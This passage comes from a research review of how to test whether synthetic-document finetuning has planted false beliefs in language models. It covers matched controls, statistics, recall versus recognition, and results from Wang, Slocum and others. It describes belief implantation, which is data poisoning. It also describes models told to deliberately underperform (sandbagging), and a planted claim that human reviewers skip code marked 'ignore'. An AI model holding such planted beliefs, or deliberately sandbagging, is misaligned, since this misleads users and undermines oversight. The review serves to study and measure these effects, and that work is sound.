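Truthful documents may strengthen the true answer, and the gap then includes their effect too. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that inflated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. They then asked how many people had been charged and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100, when the true number was 24. The models were wrong in 86 of 96 cases after the false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after the corrections. The false posts therefore produced 38 more errors than the corrections and 18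 more than neutral text. Only the second figure estimates the effect of the false posts compared with no information about the fires. In the invented example, the two controls give similar gaps, 20 and 22 points, so it hardly matters which one the researchers use.

The other problem is that a model may choose the false answer only because it is familiar. False documents about cakes mention 450°F thousands of times, while truthful ones may never mention it. A careful matched control would mention 450°F about as often in a harmless context, such as a temperature for pizza.

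A second matched control shows how much two models differ when both have learned the truth. Their totals in the example are close, 45% and 47%, but they could still disagree on many individual questions if the differences cancel out. This matters when researchers count the answers that switched from true to planted. Tian and Rizoiu counted these switches between a truthful model and a falsely trained one, then subtracted the average number of such switches between two truthful models.

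The remaining comparison uses false options that nobody planted. For the cake claim, the researchers could ask the falsely trained model to choose between 350°F and 250°F. If it now prefers 250°F as well, training may have weakened its knowledge of the true answer or taught it to favor surprising answers. In the example, it chooses unplanted falsehoods 46% of the time, compared with, say, 44% for the matched control. This general shift can explain about two of the 20 points.

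An option that the model can dismiss at once is useless as a comparison, so the unplanted options need to be as attractive as the planted ones were before training. Models often reach an answer by dismissing the alternatives. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much this helps by pooling the options of several questions about the same passage, which gave each question many more plausible wrong answers. On one reading test, accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. When they filled the list with answers to unrelated questions instead, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test.

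According to *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), educational testing guidelines often recommend that each wrong option attract around 5% of test-takers, except on very easy questions. For planted beliefs, it seems better to match the two false options by the probability the untrained model gives each.

### How many questions, facts and training runs?

Suppose a model would choose the planted answer 50% of the time without any planting, and in a test of 20 questions it chooses that answer 15 times. Of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally likely sequences of choices, 21,700 contain at least 15 planted answers, so the probability of getting at least 15 by chance is about 0.02. Many researchers would accept that as evidence of a preference. But if the model would have chosen the planted answer 60% of the time without the planting, the probability rises to about 0.13.

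Both calculations assume 20 independent questions. If all 20 are rewordings of one question about cakes, a model that chooses 450°F for one of them will probably choose it for most of the others. Let each choice have variance σ², and let any two choices have correlation ρ. The variance of the average over m choices is

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets shows how much the correlation inflates the variance. The m choices are therefore worth only

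m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 rewordings and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Two independent choices would both favor the planted answer a quarter of the time by chance alone. More rewordings hardly help, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Adding facts improves precision much more than adding questions about the same facts. The invented experiment asked 200 questions, ten about each of 20 facts. If answers about the same fact have a correlation of 0.5 and different facts are independent, those questions provide about as much information as 36 independent questions. The 95% margin of error around the score of 65% is then about 16 points, rather than the 7 points that 200 independent questions would give.

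Comparing the models fact by fact recovers some precision, since they all answer the same questions. The researchers can subtract the control's score from the falsely trained model's score for each fact and measure how much the 20 differences vary. If the differences average 20 points with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 30/√20, or 6.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34. Ovcharov likewise asked each of 400 questions four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and calculated the uncertainty from the 400 questions rather than the 1,600 answers.

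Testing more facts does not make up for having only one training run, because every answer comes from the same weights and an accident of that run can affect them all. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers, depending on the random seed. No run in either control group did so more than once. A researcher who trained with only one seed could have seen two assertions, barely more than in the controls, or eight, a large effect.

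The number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. With three false runs and three truthful ones, the clearest possible result is that every false run scores higher than every truthful one. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even this result would have a probability of 1 in 20 (0.05) if the documents made no difference. With five runs of each kind, the lowest possible probability would be 1 in 252.

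### Scores reliably below the baseline

Psychologists also use forced choice to detect people who fake memory loss. Suppose someone claims to remember none of 50 pictures. The examiner shows each picture next to a new one and asks which one the person saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 15 or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time. A person who scores that low almost certainly recognises many of the pictures and deliberately chooses the other one. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Below-Chance Blindness* that such low scores are rare even among people who are faking, so a higher score doesn't show that someone is honest.

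This reasoning works only if nobody has taught the person the wrong answers. A model trained on false documents may choose the true answer 20% of the time because the training succeeded. That score shows that the model's choices depend on the content of the options, but not that it secretly knows the truth.

A closer parallel would be a model that chooses the *planted* answer much less often than its controls do. Suppose false training lowered the score in the invented example to 20%, while both matched controls stayed near 45%. The model could hardly avoid the planted claims so consistently unless it had learned something about them from the documents. It might have learned to distrust documents of that kind. To show that the model can identify the claims it avoids, researchers would want it to pick them out in another task, such as saying which of several falsehoods it has seen before.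 They would also have to rule out several innocent explanations for the low score.

A model's preference for certain answer positions can affect its score. Cacioli told three small models to do badly on purpose on a ten-option exam in four subjects. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, above the 10% expected by chance. Llama-3-8B had mostly moved its choices to options E and F. In physics, this raised its accuracy by almost 33 points on the questions where the right answer was E. On a test with few right answers at E or F, the same preference could look like deliberate avoidance of the right answers.

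When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, got only 2% to 5% right in psychology and economics. They could avoid right answers, but the instruction to do badly hadn't made them do so. An experiment that looks for avoidance should include a direct request like this, because a model that can't avoid an answer when asked probably won't do it unasked.

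The choice of questions can also lower scores. Haiku's 20.4% on the filtered judges' exam was below chance because Ovcharov had removed the questions that it guessed correctly. Several other models scored slightly below what their position preferences predicted, apparently because they tended to choose some of the same answers as Haiku. Researchers who keep only the questions on which an untrained model rejects the planted answer will create the same effect.

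Rewriting the options is risky too. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in some questions with real legal statements taken from the answers to other questions. Without seeing the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right option 38.6% of the time before the change and 16.8% afterward. The new wrong options fit together, which made the right one look out of place. A matched control that answers exactly the same questions guards against both problems.

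### When nothing seems to have changed

If the falsely trained model and its matched control choose the planted answer equally often, the training may have had no effect, or the test may have been unable to detect one, most often because there is too little data. When Ovcharov tested models on 400 questions, with a margin of error of about five points, nine of them seemed to be guessing at random. On all 8,128 questions, several of them departed slightly from chance. In the invented experiment, an average difference of 3 points between the falsely trained model and the control would have a 95% interval from about −11 to +17, so the effect could still be quite large.

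A strong preference for the truth can also hide the change. If the share of planted choices goes from 45% to 65%, the margin rises by 0.82. For a model that starts at 2%, the same rise in the margin takes the share only to 4.4%, or from about 4 planted choices in 200 to about 9. Researchers who can read the probabilities should therefore compare margins before concluding that nothing happened.

Training may also have changed the control's score. If the truthful documents mention 450°F to correct it, they could make the control more likely to choose that phrase. The two scores could then match even though both are higher than before training. Scores from the untrained model would reveal this.

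It also helps to plant a claim that should be easy to learn, such as an event after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the probe can't detect that claim either, the training or the test is probably at fault, and the negative results for harder claims mean little.

To claim that training had no important effect, researchers must first choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If they choose 5 points and the differences again have a standard deviation of 30 across facts, they need about 140 facts, even if the average difference is exactly zero. With 24 facts, the number in Slocum and colleagues' study, the interval would extend about 13 points either way.

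## Can a model pick out a fact that it cannot state?

Psychologists distinguish recall (producing something from memory) from recognition (judging whether something presented is familiar or correct). People usually find recognition easier. If the same is true of language models, a forced-choice probe could detect a planted claim that open-ended questions miss. But a model with no hidden memory of the claim may also score higher on a forced-choice probe simply because the probe is easier.

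### Recall and recognition in people

The psychologist Endel Tulving compared recognition and recall in an experiment that Chauvet (2024) retells in *Memory GAPS*. People studied a list of words and then saw cue words, some of which came from the list. In the recognition task, they said whether the cue had been on the list. In the recall task, they named a list word that the cue brought to mind. When the cue was itself a list word, they recognised it 78% of the time but gave it as their recall answer only 69% of the time, even though they could simply repeat it. Tulving preferred the explanation that both tasks draw on the same remembered information, but naming a word takes more or better information than finding it familiar.

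Recall also depended heavily on the cue. Soon after studying the list, people named a list word for 54% of the cues strongly associated with one, but for only 4% of unrelated cues. Someone who fails to recall a word may therefore still remember it and lack only the right cue.

Chauvet gave a similar test to Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the list either in the prompt or in an earlier message. When the list was in an earlier message, the model claimed to recognise 46% of the list words, but also between 41% and 50% of the other words, so it could hardly tell them apart. Yet it named a list word for 40% of the associated cues. Recall looked better than recognition here only because the model could pass the recall test without remembering the list, since a model that always replies with a strongly associated word will often name one that happens to be on it.

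### When can two memory tests be compared?

Psychologists have long argued about a similar problem with indirect tests, which measure memory without asking about it. In one such test, people fill in the missing letters of words. They complete more of the words they saw earlier, including some they don't recognise. Some psychologists concluded that indirect tests reveal memories people can't report. Others replied that the direct test, which asks people whether they recognise a word, might just be less sensitive. For instance, someone with a faint memory of a word might say "no" out of caution but still find the word easier to complete.

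In the late 1980s, Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle proposed making the two tests as alike as possible, with the same items and kinds of response, so that only the instructions differ. For language models too, a gap between two tests can count as evidence of hidden memory only if both tests are equally sensitive to the same information.

Forced-choice and open-ended questions usually fail this requirement, most obviously because guessing helps much more with the first. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among k options for the rest. Its expected score on the forced-choice test is

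c = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives

s = (c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The correction can shrink a large gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it got half of them right. When asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. They call this difference between producing answers and checking them the generation-verification gap.

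Suppose GPT-5.4 has to choose between a correct and a false score, and it judges each one independently. It will accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the false score 2% of the time. In the remaining 27% of cases, it will accept both or neither. If it guesses at random in those cases, it will choose correctly about 84% of the time overall. A model that knew half of the scores and guessed the rest would get 75%, so 84% shouldn't be compared directly with 50%. The value of s corrected for guessing is 68%, which is 18 points above 50% instead of 34.

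Even 18 points may be too many, because the formula treats every fact as either fully known or completely unknown. A model that remembers only which team won can't state the score, but it can use this partial knowledge to reject any option in which the other team wins.

For a planted claim, a fair comparison would ask about the same facts in the same words, with and without answer options, and either allow reasoning in both tests or forbid it in both. The matched control would also take both tests. If the researchers can read the model's probabilities, they should use them for the open-ended question too; otherwise they are comparing a graded measure of choice with a yes-or-no measure of recall.

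### Sentences seen one to three times

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) is an early study of recognition in language models. Orhan trained 19 models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing them each sentence one, two or three times. The recognition test paired each studied sentence with a new one and checked which had the lower loss, meaning the model assigned it a higher probability. The recall test gave the model the first half of a studied sentence to continue.

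After a single exposure, almost all the models recognised the studied sentences with very high accuracy, but none came close to perfect recall. After three exposures, most models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly. Orhan then trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on other sentences. Its recall of the original sentences dropped sharply within the first ten training updates, but its recognition declined much less.

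The recognition test is much more sensitive than the recall test. In the recall test, the model produces its most probable token at every step, and one wrong token can make the rest of the sentence wrong. The recognition test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, and a small difference in the right direction counts as a success. The results show that training changes probabilities well before it changes what the model writes, but they can be explained without separate stores for recognition and recall.

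### Invented facts followed through training

Davidson and colleagues studied facts instead of exact sentences. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models from four families on these sentences and tested them after every pass. The models had to state the fact, accept it when it was offered, and reject a false alternative. The training included none of these tasks, and the models reasoned before answering in each task.

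In every model, verification improved before generation. At some stages, the models verified facts well above chance while generating almost none of them. The guessing correction can't explain this, because a model that had learned almost none of the facts and guessed the rest would score about 50% on verification. That is chance here, since accepting correct answers and rejecting false ones count equally. Partial knowledge could still explain some of the difference, but these models had clearly learned something that they couldn't yet state.

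The gap usually closed with more training, although some of it remained throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. It reopened when the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, because generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed. A researcher who stops planting a claim when the loss looks low enough could therefore end up with a model that recognises the claim but rarely states it.

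### Answers that never appear in a thousand attempts

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge when its internal computations rank answers more accurately than any score based on its output probabilities. They used about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often each scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

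Three of these methods matter most here. The first measures the probability that the model generates the answer. The second, a form of forced choice, measures the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The third is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The second method beat the first in every setting, and the probe beat both. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the output probabilities, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

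One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
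| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

If a test offered only Volvo and Stellantis, another car company, Gemma would favor the correct answer, Volvo, even by generation probability. If the options were Volvo and BMW, the same score would favor BMW, the wrong answer, by more than sixty to one. Gemma usually answers "BMW" when asked directly, so a researcher who saw only the first test could easily overestimate the model's knowledge. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but it was as likely to call that answer true as any other on the list.

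For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of all the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it. Ranking by generation probability never put the correct answer first in these cases, because an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts must have a very low probability. Comparing the log-probabilities of answers can therefore miss knowledge that a true-or-false question would detect.

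The probe had an advantage over the other methods, however, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions with answers marked as right or wrong. The model received no comparable training in stating whether an answer was right. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe making better use of information that also affects the model's outputs. The comparison also leaves open whether activations can count as evidence of belief.

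Much smaller models show weaker signs of the same pattern. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on six kinds of fact. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters never produced the right author for a book. The researchers also compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one, when neither was in the prompt. For every kind of fact, every model gave the right answer the higher probability at least 50% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the weights favor the right answer.

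Chance on this test is 50%, so a score at the bottom of that range would show no preference. If every score were due to chance, some of the 186 combinations of model and kind of fact should have fallen below 50%. None did, so at least some of the preferences are probably real. They may not all reflect knowledge of the particular book, because a well-known author's name could be more probable than a random name after any question about a book.

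### Why choosing can be easier than answering

The options may supply a cue that the question lacks. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of GPT-3 on facts that gave a description first and a name second. The model produced the right name 99.9% of the time when given the description, but never produced the right description when given the name. Models of this size could reverse almost every fact if the sentence was in the prompt, so the failure wasn't a general inability to reverse sentences. When trained on facts that put the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability after the description than a random name.

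In that last case, comparing the log-probabilities of names would find nothing. But if the prompt lists the names, the model can start from each name and move to the description, which is the direction it learned. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (a 2024 follow-up) found that models could handle reversed facts when the prompt included both parts, as in a multiple-choice question.

The same pattern appears with real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the preceding Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any model and were easier for nine.

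This comparison avoids the main problem with unequal tests, because guessing helps equally in both directions. It could still mislead if the multiple-choice questions were so easy that the models got nearly all of them right, which would leave little room for a difference.

The direction of the question matters in the same way for planted claims. Synthetic documents that say Roman concrete absorbs methane may teach a model to answer "methane" when asked what Roman concrete absorbs, but not to name Roman concrete when asked what absorbs methane. Listing Roman concrete among the options could then reveal an association that neither the model's own answers nor the log-probabilities show. The opening of a synthetic document could also supply the cue, much as the Wikipedia passages did for Calderon and colleagues. But the model might then be continuing a familiar kind of document without treating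 its claim as true.

Another reason is that a choice depends only on how the listed answers rank against each other, while a generated answer has to beat every other possible reply. Suppose a model that has learned the false cake claim gives these probabilities to complete replies when asked about oven temperature:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| It depends on the recipe. | 0.600 |
| Use moderate heat. | 0.250 |
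| Follow the instructions on the packet. | 0.145 |
| 450°F (planted answer) | 0.004 |
| 350°F (true answer) | 0.001 |

The planted answer is four times as probable as the true one, so the margin is log 4, or 1.39, and the planted-answer preference r is 0.8. Yet the model would give the planted answer in only about four of every 1,000 replies. A sample of 100 replies would have a 67% chance of not including it. If the model always wrote its most probable reply, the planted answer would never appear.

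A forced-choice probe would find the preference if listing the options left their ranking unchanged. This may not hold, because the options are part of the prompt and can change the probabilities. Researchers can check by comparing the log-probabilities of the two answers with and without the options listed. In this example, the log-probabilities for the open-ended question are enough to reveal the preference. With a reversed fact, the preference may appear only when the options are listed.

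### Is recognition only familiarity?

A model might choose 450°F only because the string is familiar, which is why the previous section suggested also asking about yogurt. Orhan's experiments show that training can easily create such a preference. In one, the wrong option was the studied sentence with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". The models still recognised the original with high accuracy. Both versions mean almost the same thing, so preferring the original doesn't show that a model treats it as true and the other as false.

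In another experiment, the studied items were strings of random words and the alternatives were ordinary sentences. Before training, the models found the sentences more probable. A single exposure to the strings reversed this, partly because it made ordinary sentences in general less probable. A model can therefore learn to prefer text that makes no claim.

Distractors, the wrong options in a test, can help separate familiarity from knowledge if they are as familiar as the right answer. For example, in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Classical Chinese texts and measured its perplexity on 92 real events, 92 invented ones and 92 that combined a real person and occasion with an invented action. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to the model, so familiar text should have low perplexity.

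The averages were 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for the mixed ones. Familiar names alone would have made the mixed events look more plausible than they did, so the model had learned something about which people and actions go together. This weakens the familiarity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some of the invented actions were strange in themselves, such as a scholar presenting the art of flying, and phrases from the real events were sometimes common in the training texts.

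Distractors can also come from the same set of facts as the correct answer. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song held a given position on the American charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. They had learned roughly which songs belonged to the period, but were less certain of the exact week. Using a random song as the distractor would have made their knowledge look more precise than it was.

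For a planted claim, the cleanest test would use two answers that appear equally often in the synthetic documents but belong to different questions. Suppose the documents say that cakes need 450°F and meringues need 475°F. The researcher offers both temperatures for both foods and computes the score of 450°F minus the score of 475°F. If f is the general preference for 450°F and m is the average strength of the two learned links, the scores are

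cakes: m + f

meringues: −m + f

If the results are +1.5 for cakes and +0.9 for meringues, then m, half the difference between them, is 0.3, and f, their average, is 1.2. The model gets the cake question right, but mostly because it prefers 450°F in general.

Even a large m would show only that the model links each temperature to the food it is paired with in the documents. The model might have learned the same links from text that presents both temperatures as common mistakes. Since neither option is the true answer, the researcher would still need to test 450°F against 350°F, using wording that doesn't appear in the documents.

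### From true facts to planted falsehoods

Most of this evidence concerns true or neutral facts, whereas a planted falsehood usually contradicts something the model has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues, and Calderon and colleagues tested true facts, on which the training text mostly agrees. Orhan used blog sentences that did not particularly conflict with what the models had learned, and the invented diseases had no real cures to compete with the invented ones.

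The choice format could then raise the score of the true answer more than that of the false one, because listing 350°F among the options may help the model recall it. The model could state the falsehood in its own words even though the true answer scores higher in a direct comparison. The planted answer therefore has to outscore the true one, not only a random distractor like those in the test by Fouilhé and colleagues.

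In the closest experiment to planting a falsehood, Davidson and colleagues changed facts that their models had already learned. They replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer to open-ended questions, but they accepted both answers when asked to verify each one separately. A researcher who asked only "Is 450°F correct?" could likewise see a model accept the planted claim and conclude that it had replaced the truth. The original answers were invented, and the models had learned each one from only ten sentences, so a true fact that appears in thousands of cookbooks should be harder to displace.

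It is also unclear whether recognition of a planted claim would survive further training as well as recognition of an invented fact. Davidson and colleagues trained their models further on unrelated facts, which didn't contradict what the models had learned. But ordinary text about baking would keep mentioning 350°F, which could directly weaken the false claim.

Researchers could test this by training a model on increasing numbers of false documents, with a matched control at every step. At each step, they would measure the margin between the planted and true answers on an open-ended question, then again with both answers shown. If the difference from the control appeared with fewer documents when the answers were shown, and equally familiar distractors didn't produce the same effect, the model would be recognising a planted claim that it couldn't yet state. None of these studies made that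 comparison for a falsehood that contradicts a well-known fact.

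## What have choice tests found in models trained on false facts?

Wang and colleagues trained models on twelve false claims and gave them two forced-choice tests and two open-ended ones. The models usually chose the planted answer over the true one, even for claims that contradict basic science. When the models read a full description of both versions and reasoned about which was true, they chose the true one more often, especially for the least plausible claims.

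### Twelve claims and four tests

Wang and colleagues got their main results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they usually trained on 40,000 synthetic documents. They also ran the same tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and R1 Distill 70B. Each class contained four claims.

| Class | Planted claims |
|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | The singer Liam Payne and the insurance executive Brian Thompson both survived; a Jeju Air plane landed safely at Muan airport; President Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway |
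| Before the knowledge cutoff | A judge upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package; twelve nations are bidding for the 2034 World Cup; a dispute over cryptocurrency regulation led to the killing of Cash App's founder; Daniel Penny helped Jordan Neely on the New York subway |
| Egregious | Cakes need a 450°F oven; gravity follows an inverse-cube law; astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024; the results of arithmetic depend on where it is done |

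The egregious class is rather mixed, so an average over its four claims may hide large differences between them.

The forced-choice tests were MCQ Knowledge, which may leave out the true answer, and MCQ Distinguish, which lists both the planted answer and the true one. In Open-Ended Belief, the model answered a question in its own words, and another language model judged whether the reply matched the planted claim or the truth. In Generative Distinguish, the model read the universe contexts for both versions and reasoned about which was more likely to be true.

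In all three classes of claims, the finetuned models picked the planted answer more often than models that weren't finetuned in MCQ Knowledge, and favored it over the truth in MCQ Distinguish. Their Open-Ended Belief replies also tended to fit the planted claim. Generative Distinguish scores were highest for claims about events after the cutoff and fell steadily to their lowest for egregious claims.

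For the egregious claims, the untrained models scored close to zero on every test except MCQ Knowledge, where they picked the falsehood about half the time, twice the rate expected from random guessing. These figures are approximate readings of the charts in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, the replication mentioned earlier.

That 50% probably depends on how the questions were written. The replication trained Llama 3.3 70B on the false claim that honey spoils quickly, and before that training the model scored near zero even on MCQ Knowledge. A score so far below 25% suggests that the options usually included the true answer or that the planted one looked absurd. This was an informal study of a single claim, with 50 questions per test, but it shows how much the baseline can change when someone else writes the questions.

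### Why events after the cutoff are hard to score

False claims about events after a model's knowledge cutoff are easy to plant, but it is hard to tell how much the training contributed. Wang and colleagues chose newsworthy real events, which tend to be surprising, and planted less surprising versions in which, for example, people survive or a plane lands. As a result, models sometimes preferred the false answer on MCQ Distinguish before they had seen any synthetic documents.

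The open-ended questions avoid that problem, but models refuse to answer some of them, as described earlier. Slocum and colleagues report the same refusal rates. Both groups scored only the answered questions.

Suppose that before finetuning, a model answers 50 out of 100 questions about such an event and gives the planted answer to 20 of them (40%). After finetuning, it answers the same 50 and 30 more, and gives the planted answer to 64 of the 80 (80%). If it gave the planted answer to all 30 additional questions, it gave it to only 34 of the original 50 (68%). The rise on the questions it answered both times would then be 28 points instead of 40. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for the questions that the model answered both before and after finetuning.

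### Where choices and free answers disagree

Wang and colleagues also tested models without finetuning, putting the false universe context in the system prompt instead. For the more plausible claims, prompting worked as well as SDF or better. For the egregious ones it worked much worse, but the size of the gap depended on the test. According to the replication's estimates from the charts, prompted models still chose the planted answer about 70% of the time on MCQ Distinguish but did poorly on both open-ended tests.

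A model can therefore choose an egregious falsehood over the truth most of the time even when the falsehood is only in its prompt. If a finetuned model had scored 70% on the same questions, that score alone wouldn't have shown that SDF did more than a prompt could. According to the replication, MCQ Knowledge can hardly separate finetuned models from prompted ones, MCQ Distinguish is borderline, and the open-ended tests separate them best.

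Wang and colleagues then put the *true* universe context in the finetuned models' system prompt. On MCQ Distinguish, the models switched to the true answer, but their scores on the two open-ended tests fell much less. Choices between listed answers thus seem to follow a description in the prompt readily, whether it is true or false. The small change on Generative Distinguish isn't surprising, because that test already includes the true description.

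The gravity model used the false law in Open-Ended Belief but recognised the true one in Generative Distinguish. Both tests are open-ended, so it would be too simple to conclude that models believe the planted claim when they answer freely and the truth when they see options. Generative Distinguish does resemble a forced choice, however, because the model has to decide between two versions. Compared with MCQ Distinguish, it adds a detailed description of the truth and asks the model to reason. Because it makes both changes at once, the results don't show which of them helped the model to recover the true law.

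Both the choice tests and the open-ended questions show that SDF moves answers to direct questions towards the planted claim. Their results differ most when the claim is egregious or the prompt contains one of the two descriptions. For a plausible claim and a neutral prompt, MCQ Distinguish and Open-Ended Belief usually support the same conclusion.

### Twenty-four claims in Llama 3.3 70B

Slocum and colleagues doubled the number of claims to 24 and added the "subtle" class. They planted one claim at a time, using the mixture of synthetic documents and web pages described earlier. The synthetic documents for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to write with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

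With 10,000 documents, the models already gave the planted answer at high rates on MCQ Distinguish and Open-Ended Belief when the claim was subtle or concerned an event before the cutoff. For egregious claims, scores were still improving at 40,000 documents, the most used in that experiment. Scores also kept rising on Context Comparison, a harder test in which the model reads the universe contexts. SDF could therefore plant most of the claims well enough to change direct answers, but some egregious ones remained difficult to plant.

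Adding a system prompt that asserted the false claim didn't solve this. It slightly raised the finetuned models' scores on subtle claims and on events before the cutoff, but significantly lowered them on egregious claims. Perhaps strongly asserting an absurd claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to treat it as suspect, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Final scores alone can mislead about the effect of plausibility, because plausible claims start with an advantage. For example, a model might choose a plausible planted answer 60% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, and an egregious one 1% of the time before and 50% afterwards. The plausible claim ends with a higher score, but its margin in log-odds rises by only 2.5, compared with 4.6 for the egregious claim. The egregious claim is harder to get the model to accept, even though training shifts the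 model's preference further.

The earlier finding that an untrained model's choice probabilities predict how well SDF will work may be partly due to plausible claims starting with higher probabilities. To find out whether training also shifts the model's choices more for plausible claims, researchers would need to compare the changes in the margin.

### What kind of false text works best?

Both groups found that models trained on more documents chose the planted answer more often. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents several times, and its scores on all the tests rose with each pass.

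Repeating a small set of documents sometimes works less well than writing more of them. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model saw each one more often. This made little difference for the plausible claims. But for the egregious claim that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment, the score on Open-Ended Belief fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

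This can be reconciled with their experiment on document diversity, because even the least varied corpus there contained 40,000 separate texts. Together, the two results suggest that for direct questions about an egregious claim, the number of different texts matters more than the number of kinds of text.

Wang and colleagues compared one million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context with one million tokens of revised synthetic documents. The two worked about equally well on Generative Distinguish, their hardest test. This fits the earlier finding that consistency matters more than realism, since paraphrases of the universe context are unlikely to contradict it.

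Slocum and colleagues had Claude change the people and institutions in the documents to make the documents look more or less credible, but this had no strong effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, particularly on Context Comparison. This rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the drop may not be due to the missing jargon.

Training on invented conversations in which an assistant asserted the claim worked about as well as training on documents, provided the model also learned to predict the user's messages. Training only on the assistant's replies, the usual practice, worked less well. Plain explanatory text was also less effective than documents, even with the same number of tokens.

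The training method also matters. Both groups usually used LoRA, a kind of finetuning that takes less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. For egregious claims in Llama 3.3 70B, Wang and colleagues got better results by training all the weights. Slocum and colleagues tried the smallest possible LoRA update, which did much worse after one pass through the documents but planted beliefs strongly after ten. A failed implantation may therefore reflect too short a training run rather than a claim that the model can't absorb.

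### Mixing false text with true text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of false texts. Each fact had a plausible wrong answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the object that hockey players hit. The texts imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and academic writing.

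| Share of false text | How often the models gave the planted answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% |
| 50% | Over 60% for most models |
| 90% or 100% | 79–91% |

Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false text increased. For the model with 3 billion parameters, they fell from 35% at the lowest share to 15% at the highest. The models also gave the planted answer more consistently, so the false text did more than confuse them.

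The figures for the 10% mixture are less conclusive because Churina and colleagues tested no mixture without false text, and small models sometimes get even familiar facts wrong. So we can't tell how many of the wrong answers (21–28%) the false text caused. The much higher rates at 50% and above are harder to explain as ordinary mistakes.

The results also don't show whether larger models resist false text better. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the fewest planted answers, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave the most when nearly all the text was false. But most of the gaps between models are smaller than the margin of error. With 52 facts, that margin is about 12 points either way on a rate of 25%, not counting differences between training runs.

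These percentages describe what the models wrote. Churina and colleagues also compared the summed log-probabilities of the two answers, subtracting the planted answer's score from the true one's, and they treat a negative result as a preference for the falsehood. Longer answers tend to have lower sums, so a planted answer such as "cluster headache" is probably at some disadvantage against the true one, "migraine", though this doesn't affect comparisons of the same question before and after training.

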